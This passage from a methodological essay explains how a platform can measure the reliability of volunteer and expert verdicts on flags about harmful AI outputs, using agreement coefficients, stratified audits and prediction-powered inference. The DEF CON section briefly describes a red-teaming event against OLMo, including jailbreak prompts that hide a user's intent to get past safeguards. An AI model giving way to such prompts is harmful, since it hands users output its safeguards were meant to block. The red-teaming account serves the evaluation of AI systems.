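People who never look at the flags will also agree some of the time. In an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, two people decide whether pictures contain a guitar by rolling dice, and each says yes only on a six. They agree on 72% of the pictures, since (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.72. An *agreement coefficient* therefore compares raw agreement with the agreement that chance would give:

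coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. In the table, *q* is the share of yes votes among all votes, *a* and *b* are the shares of yes votes for two reviewers, and N is the total number of votes.

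| Coefficient | Chance agreement for yes/no votes | Can reviewers change from flag to flag? | Can votes be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | No, it compares two particular reviewers | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | *q*² + (1 − *q*)² | Yes | No, every flag needs the same number of votes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) × N/(N − 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*q*(1 − *q*) | Yes, in its general form | Yes, in its general form |

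For yes/no votes, alpha is Fleiss's kappa with a small-sample correction, which hardly matters once there are a few hundred votes. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point harm scale, ratings of 1 and 2 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Cohen's kappa can be higher when one reviewer is stricter than the other, even if raw agreement is the same. Suppose that reviewers A and B judge 100 flags and agree on 70%, with both saying yes to 40 and no to 30. If each says yes to 15 of the other 30, Cohen's kappa is 0.39. If A says yes to all 30, it is 0.44. Hayes and Krippendorff object that a systematic disagreement should not improve a measure of reliability. Artstein and Poesio, however, argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that when a strict and a lenient reviewer do agree, we have more reason to trust the verdict than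 when two like-minded people agree. But they also recommend Fleiss's kappa or alpha for judging a whole procedure whose reviewers could be anyone from the pool, as on a volunteer platform.

### Volunteers who come, go and skip flags

Volunteers rarely all vote on every flag. Alpha can still be calculated because it uses pairs of votes, whoever cast them, and weights the pairs so that every vote counts equally. If one flag has three yes votes and one no, and another has two yes votes, then three of the first flag's six pairs disagree, or half, and none of the second's do. Weighting each flag's share by its number of votes gives a disagreement of (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 6, or one third. A flag with a single vote is left out because it has no pairs.

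In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how well an election challenger was doing, but supplied only 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.76, but it doesn't account for why the other 41 ratings are missing. If volunteers tend to skip the flags they find hard, the remaining votes will make the pool look more consistent than it is.

The platform doesn't need several votes on every flag either. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports about AI models on how they covered social impacts. Two volunteers, not always the same pair, independently scored each item in samples of 140 and 250, and alpha was 0.75 and 0.83 respectively. The volunteers weren't judging harm, but the platform could check a random sample of its flags in the same way.

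### The thousand flags again

In our example, reviewers were unanimous on 520 flags and split on 480, so raw agreement is (520 + 480/3) / 1,000, or 0.68. Half of all votes were yes, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Fleiss's kappa is then

(0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

Alpha and AC1 are also 0.36 to two decimals. Reviewers achieved a bit over a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

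If we treat the flags as a random sample, the 95% interval for alpha runs from about 0.32 to 0.40. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend *bootstrapping* for such intervals, which means recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the data. Gwet has derived a formula for alpha's variance that avoids the resampling.

The random-error account from the previous section, in which reviewers are right 80% of the time and half the flags are right, gives exactly this figure. If each reviewer has accuracy *p*, two of them match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and kappa is (2*p* − 1)². An accuracy of 0.80 gives 0.36, and so does the mirror solution of 0.20. People who prefer agreement statistics can therefore say that the 80% accuracy estimate is the 0.36 with assumptions added, and that a platform can publish the 0.36 without choosing between the two solutions.

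The 0.36 applies to single reviewers, but the platform acts on three votes together. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a three-vote average as 3 × 0.36 / (1 + 2 × 0.36), or 0.63. If another three volunteers from the same pool reviewed the flags, we should expect their shares of yes votes to correlate with this panel's at roughly 0.63. Their ranking of the flags would be fairly similar, though many flags with split votes would change position.

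### When nearly every vote is yes

Suppose that two reviewers judge 100 flags on each of two platforms.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with even votes | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Platform with mostly yes votes | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The reviewers disagree on ten flags in each case, but kappa nearly halves because of the *base-rate effect*. On the platform with mostly yes votes, each reviewer says yes to 90 flags, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.18, and here it exceeds chance by 0.08.

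Artstein and Poesio think the low score is fair, though many researchers find it absurd when agreement is so high. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is common, people can agree often without doing so. They show that kappa is then close to the share of one reviewer's rare verdicts that the other reviewer also gives. Here B rejected only five of the ten flags that A rejected, which is a bad result if the platform wants reviewers to catch false flags.

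AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for lopsided votes, has the opposite weakness. If two volunteers each say yes to 90% of flags at random, without reading them, they agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. AC1 alone could therefore make careless approval look like good reviewing.

Kappa can also make reviewers look less reliable than they are. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.36 when half the flags are right. If only a tenth of the flags were right, the same accuracy would give a lower kappa, 0.17, while AC1 would rise to 0.48. A platform's kappa may therefore drop from one year to the next only because the mix of flags changed, and platforms can't safely compare coefficients unless their votes are about equally lopsided.

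Researchers who rate AI safety often run into this because unsafe outputs may be rare. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight model releases, reports in its appendix low alpha, moderate raw agreement and high AC2 (a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses) for the same harm ratings. Most of the disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which generates artificial counselling conversations, dropped alpha for safety and reported that raters agreed on 91% of sessions. However, two raters who each called a random 5% of sessions unsafe would agree on 90.5%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha, which is better practice. A harm platform could also publish the counts, so that readers can calculate any coefficient.

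### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

A kappa of 0.36 is "fair" on the best-known scale, which comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They label values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". But they describe these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

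The stricter cut-offs go back to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. According to Artstein and Poesio, computational linguists adopted them after the linguist Jean Carletta told them in 1996 that content analysts regarded values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. But Krippendorff had proposed the lower figure very cautiously, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio consider the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art".

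By these rules, our platform's reviews are either "fair" or unusable. The stricter rule is demanding: under the random-error account, with half the flags right, an alpha of 0.667 requires reviewers who are right about 91% of the time, and 0.80 requires about 95%. Majority votes can be useful even when reviewers are much less accurate. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that fixed thresholds suit trained coders in a laboratory better than diverse crowds judging subjective questions. They cite work on toxic online comments in which agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4, so our 0.36 would be normal there.

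A threshold makes more sense if it is based on what the platform will do with the verdicts. Closing someone's account because of one volunteer's vote should require more consistency than choosing which flags staff read first. Hayes and Krippendorff advise researchers to set the minimum in advance and then estimate the chance that true reliability is below it. In their newspaper example, that chance was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

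### Coefficients from AI harm ratings

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report agreement on harm from AI ranging from below chance to almost perfect. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), an expert panel marked the harmful steps in tasks for AI agents. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had annotators rate how harmful four AI models' answers were when testers tried to provoke them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared automated evaluators on the answers of models that look up documents. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked psychiatrists to rate AI answers to invented messages from people in distress.

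| Study | What the raters judged | Raters | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Whether each step was harmful | Expert panel | Fleiss's kappa 0.82 |
| Van Doren and Ford | Harm of 2,904 answers, from 1 to 5 | 17 annotators | Alpha about 0.80 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Safety of answers | 4 automated evaluators | Fleiss's kappa 0.56 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Severity of potential harm in 360 answers, from 1 to 5 | 3 psychiatrists | Alpha −0.001 |
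| Jafari and colleagues | Whether the same answers were clear about the AI's limits, from 1 to 5 | 3 psychiatrists | Alpha −0.203 |

The expert panel had a narrow question, detailed guidelines and training. Van Doren and Ford's 0.80 is harder to interpret because they pooled four models whose rates of harmful answers ran from about 11% to 62%. Alpha compares disagreement about the same answer with variation across all answers, so mixing a very safe model with a very unsafe one tends to raise it. Agreement was notably lower on the safest model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to the model's many refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm, which would make it another case of the base-rate effect.

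AI judges don't necessarily agree more than people. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a test of systems that generate audio and video, had three AI judges rate 32,592 outputs as harmful or safe, and they were unanimous on 62%. With three judges, that implies raw agreement of 75%. Chance agreement on a yes/no question is at least 50% by Fleiss's method, so Fleiss's kappa can't be above 0.50. Kappa is 0.69 for the 1,000 Llama responses in the ForeSight study, whose votes we fitted in the previous section.

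The psychiatrists' results are the most worrying for a harm platform, because they were qualified and had spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales. Their near-zero alpha for severity probably overstates their disagreement. One psychiatrist's average was 4.73 out of 5, so many ratings were crowded at one end of the scale, and even on the model that divided them most, their scores differed from the group's average by only about half a point. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high scores on the harm scales as more harm. If the raters were also unsure whether a high score meant more harm, that would have lowered agreement.

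Their disagreement about the AI's limits can't be explained this way. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist rated 4. In interviews, the stricter one said an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

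### Wrong together, or answering different questions

Agreement statistics can't detect a mistake that every reviewer makes. Reviewers who all followed the drug-dose guideline from the paracetamol example would get an alpha of 1. Artstein and Poesio accept this and note that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Low agreement is ambiguous as well, because reviewers may be answering different questions. Suppose half of them judge whether the output broke a rule, half judge whether it was harmful, and nobody ever makes a mistake. Suppose also that the two questions have different answers for 30% of flags. Two random reviewers answer the same question half the time, and then they always agree. Otherwise, they agree on 70% of flags. Raw agreement is therefore 85%, and kappa is 0.70 if votes are evenly split, even though all of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question.

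Defenders of agreement statistics reply that this is what the statistics are for. The platform can ask reviewers about the rule and the harm separately, measure agreement on each, and check whether agreement improves. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed more if their instructions had stated whether an answer needed an explicit reminder. Defenders can also point out that they never claimed to measure correctness, and that a latent-truth model fitted to the paracetamol votes would estimate that the reviewers were near-perfect.

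I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but better instructions can produce agreement on a standard that many people would reject, as they might reject a rule about explicit reminders, and a platform that wants to raise its alpha has an incentive to write simple rules. The reply also doesn't answer outsiders' main question, which is what share of the flags are right. An alpha of 0.36 is compatible with half of them being right or, under other assumptions, a much larger or smaller share. Even if every flag has a right answer, the votes alone establish only that at least one vote is wrong whenever reviewers disagree.

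### A second panel

Wong and colleagues offer a stronger version of the approach, called *cross-replication reliability*. Two panels judge the same items, and the researcher measures agreement between the panels as well as within each. The panels might come from different countries, or one might be made up of volunteers and the other of trained staff.

To calculate it for yes/no votes, the analyst pairs each vote from panel X with each vote from panel Y on the same flag and finds the share of pairs that disagree. The next step is to find the share that would disagree if the flags had nothing to do with the votes. With yes rates *x* and *y*, that is *x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*. Then

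cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Cross-kappa will be low if members of the same panel disagree with one another, even if both panels share the same standard. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by √(agreement within X × agreement within Y). The result, *normalised cross-kappa*, approximates the correlation between the panels' average scores after correcting for disagreement within each panel.

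They tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Paid raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made the judgments, and the videos, platform and form were the same in each city.

| Expression | Panels | Agreement within each panel | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
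| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On contentment, raters in each city agreed reasonably well with one another but not at all with those in the other city. Someone who saw only the Kuala Lumpur data would have called the agreement "substantial". On awe, agreement was poor within both cities, yet the two cities' averages were fairly similar. The data concern faces, so we don't know how often either pattern occurs with harm flags, but we couldn't detect either one from a single alpha.

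Suppose that a second panel on our platform also said yes to half of the 1,000 flags and had an alpha of 0.36. If votes from different panels disagreed on 32% of pairs, the same rate as within each panel, cross-kappa would be 0.36 and the normalised figure would be 1. If they disagreed on 41%, cross-kappa would be 0.18 and the normalised figure would be 0.5, which would mean that the platform's verdicts depend a good deal on whom it recruits.

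Replicating a random subset of the flags would be enough, provided each panel gives at least two votes per flag. Wong and colleagues suggest using trusted annotators for the second panel. If the volunteers agree with each other much more than the trusted annotators do, the volunteers may be colluding or the guidelines may have become too simple. The comparison could expose the paracetamol rule if the trusted annotators judged harm for themselves, but not if they had the same guideline.

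A platform with only its original panel would publish the agreement along with the yes rate and the question it asked:

> "We asked three reviewers, working separately, whether each of 1,000 flags was right. Half of their votes were yes, and two reviewers of the same flag agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.36, 95% interval: 0.32 to 0.40). These figures measure how consistent our reviewers are, not how many flags are right."

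## Third view: let experts judge a sample

Supporters of the third view would find out how many flags are right by *adjudication*, in which the platform appoints people to judge flags against a written standard and treats their decisions as the answer. Researchers sometimes adjudicate everything. For *Multi2AV-Safety*, three people with at least four years of AI safety research each judged 32,592 outputs, and their majority verdict served as the reference. A platform with a steady stream of flags can rarely do that, but its experts can judge a random sample, and the platform can calculate how far off the result might be for the rest.

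People who favour adjudication want someone to be accountable for each verdict. An adjudicator can give reasons and admit a mistake, whereas nobody is responsible for the majority vote of three anonymous volunteers, and a submitter can't ask a statistical model why it gave a flag a probability of 0.8. An audit also needs fewer statistical assumptions than a latent-truth model, and it works even if all the volunteers share the same misconception. But it assumes that the experts are right, or at least that the platform knows how often they are wrong.

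### Auditing 200 of the thousand flags

The simplest audit draws 200 of our 1,000 flags at random. If the experts uphold half of them, the estimate of flag precision is 50%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

or 6.9 points. The margin depends on how many flags the experts judge, and hardly at all on how many the platform receives, so 200 verdicts would be about as informative for a platform with 100,000 flags. Narrower margins get expensive quickly. At a quarter of an hour per flag, 200 verdicts take 50 hours, and a margin of 3 points would take about 1,070 verdicts.

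The platform can do better because it already has three votes on every flag. It can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the flags into groups by their votes and drawing a random sample from each group. Suppose the experts judge 50 flags from each.

| Yes votes | Flags in group | Upheld, out of 50 | Share upheld | Estimated right flags in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260 | 48 | 96% | 250 |
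| 2 | 240 | 38 | 76% | 182 |
| 1 | 240 | 12 | 24% | 58 |
| 0 | 260 | 2 | 4% | 10 |

The last column adds up to 500, so the estimate is again 50%. The margin depends on the sum of W² × *p*(1 − *p*)/50 over the four groups, where W is the group's share of all flags and *p* is the share of its audited flags that the experts upheld. That sum is 0.000524, and multiplying its square root by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.5 points. A simple random sample would need about 480 flags to match it. The experts nearly always gave the same verdict within the unanimous groups, so a few audits there are enough for a precise estimate. Moving some audits from the unanimous groups to the split ones would shrink the margin a little more, to 4.3 points.

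These margins are slightly simplified. If the platform only wants to describe these 1,000 flags, the margins fall to 4.0 points for the stratified sample and 6.2 for the simple one, because the experts have judged a fifth of the flags. If it wants to describe future flags, the stratified margin rises from 4.5 to about 5.1, because the 1,000 flags are themselves a sample.

The audit also provides an estimate of the volunteers' mistakes. Of the 500 flags that the majority upheld, an estimated 432 are right and 68 are wrong, and the majority rejected another 68 right ones. Under the random-error account, in which reviewers are right 80% of the time, there would be 52 mistakes of each kind. If the experts are always right, they would then uphold about 49, 40, 10 and 1 of the 50 flags in each group, which is close to the actual counts. The audit also rules out the mirror solution, in which a unanimous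 yes almost always means that the flag is wrong.

### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general way to combine expert verdicts with cheap ones, which may come from volunteers or from an AI model. Ratings of toxicity are among the applications that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists. The platform needs cheap verdicts on all its flags and expert verdicts on a random sample. It then calculates

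estimate = expert share in the sample + λ × (cheap share among all flags − cheap share in the sample)

where each share is a share of flags upheld and λ is a weight that the platform chooses in advance.

Suppose the experts judge a simple random sample of 200 flags and uphold 106, or 53%. The volunteers' majority upheld 54% of the same sample but only 50% of all 1,000 flags, so the sample happened to include too many flags that looked valid. With λ set to 1, the estimate becomes 53 + (50 − 54), or 49%. With λ set to 0, the platform ignores the volunteers and reports 53%. The best λ here is about 0.73, which gives 50%. If the majority matches the experts on 86% of flags, as it did in the stratified audit, the margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 5.1 with λ set to 1 and to 4.8 with the best λ. The stratified audit still does slightly better because it separates unanimous votes from split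 ones.

The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight even when the volunteers' verdicts are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out. If the volunteers follow the drug-dose guideline from the paracetamol example, they will uphold too many flags both overall and in the sample, so the excess cancels out.

The method is less useful when the cheap verdicts are poor. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the expert sample can shrink by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between cheap and expert verdicts. In our example R² is about 0.53, so 94 expert verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 200 would without the cheap verdicts. If an AI judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.3 with the experts', the sample could shrink by 9%.

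### Why experts shouldn't see only the disputed flags

Platforms usually send experts the difficult or consequential flags, such as those that reviewers disagreed on, that a submitter appealed, or that could get an account closed. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but their verdicts then give a misleading estimate of how reliable flags are overall.

Suppose our platform asks experts to check only the flags that the majority upheld. The experts would confirm 86% of them, and the platform might announce that 86% of all its flags are right. It might also conclude that its reviewers never miss a right flag, because the 68 right flags they rejected would never reach an expert. If the experts instead checked only flags whose rejection was appealed, and those were typical of rejected flags, they would find 14% of them right. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when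 patients who test positive on a cheap test are more likely to get the definitive one.

If the experts judged only split flags, they would uphold 50%, which is the right answer only because our example is symmetrical. The volunteers would look much less accurate than they are, since a single vote matches the expert verdict on 59% of split flags, compared with 78% of all flags.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem by itself. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that an item's chance of getting a human label depends on neither that label nor the LLM judge's label. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in the field assumes that researchers choose items without regard to earlier verdicts, though some recent methods relax this assumption.

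Unequal chances of selection don't bias the estimate if the platform knows them and corrects for them. It can send every appealed flag to the experts as long as it also draws a random sample of the others and weights each group by its true size, as we did with the four vote groups.

### When the experts make mistakes

Experts have a sensitivity and a specificity too. If the platform knows both, it can work backwards from the share of flags that they upheld:

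flag precision = (share upheld + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Suppose the experts uphold 58% of a random sample, and their sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Then flag precision is (0.58 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 60%. To check this, suppose 600 of 1,000 flags are right. The experts uphold 540 of those and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, which makes 580, or 58%.

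The estimate depends heavily on the two error rates. If the experts are lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75, the same 58% implies that only 47% of flags are right. If they are strict, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95, it implies that 76% are right.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the experts tell right flags from wrong ones. It is 1 for perfect experts and 0 for people who vote at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, so a J of 0.8 widens the margin of error by a quarter even if the platform knows the experts' error rates exactly.

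*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error rates measured in one setting can be badly misleading in another. AI judges graded two AI models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Corrections that assumed a judge had the same error rates for both models could rank the worse model above the better one with high confidence. A harm platform runs the same risk if it measures its experts' error rates on text flags and applies them to image flags.

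Our stratified audit has a similar problem. The experts upheld 96% of the flags with three yes votes, and a correction that assumes they judge 90% of right flags and 90% of wrong flags correctly would put the share of right flags at 107.5%. The experts may have been lucky in that group, or they may rarely err on easy flags and often err on hard ones, in which case a single pair of error rates doesn't describe them.

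The platform also has to estimate the experts' error rates. It could add flags to the sample whose answers it knows from its logs, but those would test the experts on what the system produced, not on whether the output was harmful. Alternatively, it could fit a latent-truth model to several experts' verdicts, but that would bring back the assumptions the audit was meant to avoid.

The same formula can correct the volunteers' verdicts if the platform treats the experts as always right. For that task, Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference gives a smaller margin in large samples. In our example with 200 randomly chosen flags, the margin is about 6.5 points with the formula and 5.1 with prediction-powered inference at a weight of 1.

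### Two days at DEF CON

In August 2024, the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas hosted a public test of adjudication. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days they filed 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

A vendor panel judged the reports, with members from the Allen Institute and its partner in OLMo's safety programme, UL Research Institutes. The rubric covered *significance* (whether the flaw was important), *evidence* (whether the report supported its claim), and *consistency* (whether the behaviour violated the model's documentation). The organisers had written lofty documentation so that there would be many possible violations.

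The panel reviewed each report like a small scientific paper, checking the easy points first. It sent most reports back at that stage because the flaw wasn't significant. The most common reason was that the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. A single bad answer may be due to chance, so the panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

Participants found this frustrating, and the panel changed its criteria twice on the first day. It first added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 prize for systematic flaws. That brought in many jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide the user's intent to get past a model's safeguards, and at the end of that day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. A single jailbreak prompt could therefore count as a valid report on Friday afternoon but not on Saturday morning, and an acceptance rate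 for the whole event would mix several standards. One security engineer complained about both the original rule and the second change, but later produced systematic evidence and won $2,350.

The panel had a written rubric but still had to make judgment calls about what counts as harm. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and refusing a user with a harmless purpose could be a mistake too. Others, such as certain depictions of religious figures, were illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable or even celebrated in another. The panel also needed outside knowledge, for example to tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and it consulted legal experts on some reports. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge every report only because the hackers were so alike, and they expect a wider public to send in reports that need more specialised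 knowledge.

### How incident editors decide

Editors of the AI Incident Database decide only whether an event belongs in an archive of allegations. The database calls its criteria "adaptive" because editors keep adding rules. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. They note that the database doesn't define harm strictly and tells contributors to document a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred.

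The current guide by Atherton and McGregor is more specific. To decide whether an AI system is implicated, an editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An unjustified account suspension may be serious enough to include, but a chatbot outage is not, even with thousands of complaints, unless it led to something worse. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, that counts as near harm. Editors may depart from the rules when following them would make a record less accurate or less fair, but they should explain important departures in a note. The guide also warns editors against applying one country's assumptions about privacy or harm everywhere.

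Rules of this kind make editors more consistent but don't eliminate disagreement. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for classifying the harms in the archive. The scheme's designers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures, but annotators still differed, partly because of their personal and cultural experience.

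Some questions can't be answered. A company may have lost the logs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. In another of the schemes that Paeth and colleagues discuss, annotators mark each technical cause as known or potential and record their reasons. A harm platform could likewise let its experts answer "can't tell". If they upheld 90 of 200 randomly chosen flags, rejected 90 and couldn't decide on 20, the platform should report that between 45% and 55% of the sampled flags are right, and widen that range by the sampling margin.

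### Are experts more often right than volunteers?

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, and 1,128 Americans rated the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

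*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported less encouraging results. Laypeople and fact-checkers judged 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting rules nor machine-learning models that used the crowd's ratings identified false news as well as the professionals did. Both approaches worked best with ratings from people who knew a lot about politics. This study may be the closer parallel to harm flags, because many flags concern outputs that nobody has investigated yet. Both studies judged crowds against fact-checkers, so neither could show where a crowd was right and the fact-checkers were wrong.

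For AI outputs, there is more evidence about how well experts agree than about how often they are right. For *Code Red!* (2025), three of the paper's authors labelled AI models' answers to programming requests by how harmful they were. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had two professionals from the internet industry judge the actions of AI agents that operate phones, with a third to settle disagreements. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues asked clinicians to rate simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of them at risk of suicide. The table also includes the psychiatrists from the previous section. Jafari and colleagues summarised the psychiatrists' ratings mainly with the intraclass correlation, on which values below 0.40 count as poor.

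| Study | Experts | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code Red!* | 3 authors | 1,000 answers | Alpha 0.95 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 90 conversations | Alpha 0.77 |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 2 industry professionals | 198 agent outputs | Kappa, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.85 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 answers | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality rated |

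The two clinical studies are the most useful comparison because both had trained mental-health professionals rate how chatbots respond to people in distress. Bentley and colleagues used a 30-item form, with many items about observable behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to score broad qualities such as empathy, and the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention disorders.

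The form probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Even so, their most common disagreement was that one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

A detailed form also shifts part of the decision from the experts to the people who design the form. Bentley and colleagues note that there are no universal guidelines yet on what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal, so the rubric's designers had to set a standard themselves, drawing on research, clinical guidelines and public comments. The clinicians then mostly had to check whether the chatbot met that standard, so their agreement is little evidence that the standard is right.

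Whether experts are more often right therefore depends on which of a flag's claims they judge. On questions of fact, experts who can read the logs or know the chemistry have an obvious advantage, though they still make slips. In *Code Red!*, one of the two main sources of disagreement was that labellers overlooked a short warning inside a long answer, a mistake that a second look would fix. On questions about a rule, training helps, and the rule's owner has an authority that no volunteer has.

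The case for experts is weaker on questions of value. A psychiatrist should know more than a volunteer about how a chatbot's answer might affect a person in distress, although Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. But even perfect predictions wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. One of their psychiatrists looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and never ask again. Each applied a recognised clinical outlook, and some flags may have more than one defensible verdict under the same written standard.

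A careful platform would therefore ask its experts about fact, rule and harm separately. It would also have two experts judge each flag independently, have a third settle any disagreements, and publish how often the first two disagreed.

### When the developer is the judge

At DEF CON, the Allen Institute judged complaints about its own model, and OpenAI's staff do much the same when they sort reports to its safety bounty. A developer may save money and embarrassment by rejecting a flag, so outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's report of low flag precision.

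The developer may also control the standard. One DEF CON participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, although according to its documentation, the model seemed suitable for this. The panel accepted the point and changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. The change helps people who read the documentation, but a later report of the same behaviour would no longer count as a violation, even if a user had lost a court case because of it.

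Defenders of developer panels reply that outsiders know too little about the system. While processing reports, the OLMo panel discovered that the event's setup applied the model's safety filter more permissively than expected, a detail participants couldn't see. Developers can also make their decisions easier to check. The event's software recorded every prompt and output, and volunteers who took the participants' side helped them argue their cases with the panel. Outside experts can also have their own interests, as did the clinicians who worked for the rubric's owner.

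These replies are convincing for questions of fact and rule, where the developer has the logs and owns the rule. They don't give the developer any special authority on harm, and the platform can measure how much the choice of judge matters there. Suppose the developer's staff judge 200 randomly chosen flags and uphold half. An outside panel then judges the same flags without seeing the staff's verdicts. It upholds 20 that the staff rejected and rejects 6 that they upheld. The developer's figure is then lower by 14 flags, or 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The platform should publish both figures, because the gap might come from the developer's self-interest, the outsiders' ignorance of the system, or an honest disagreement about what counts as harm.

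If outside experts had carried out the stratified audit of our 1,000 flags, the platform could publish:

> "Experts from outside the company applied our published standard to 200 of these 1,000 flags, 50 drawn at random from each vote group. We estimate that 50% of the 1,000 flags meet the standard, plus or minus 4.5 points. That margin accounts for sampling error, but not for mistakes by the experts or disagreement with the standard."

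## Fourth view: uphold a flag when people of different viewpoints agree

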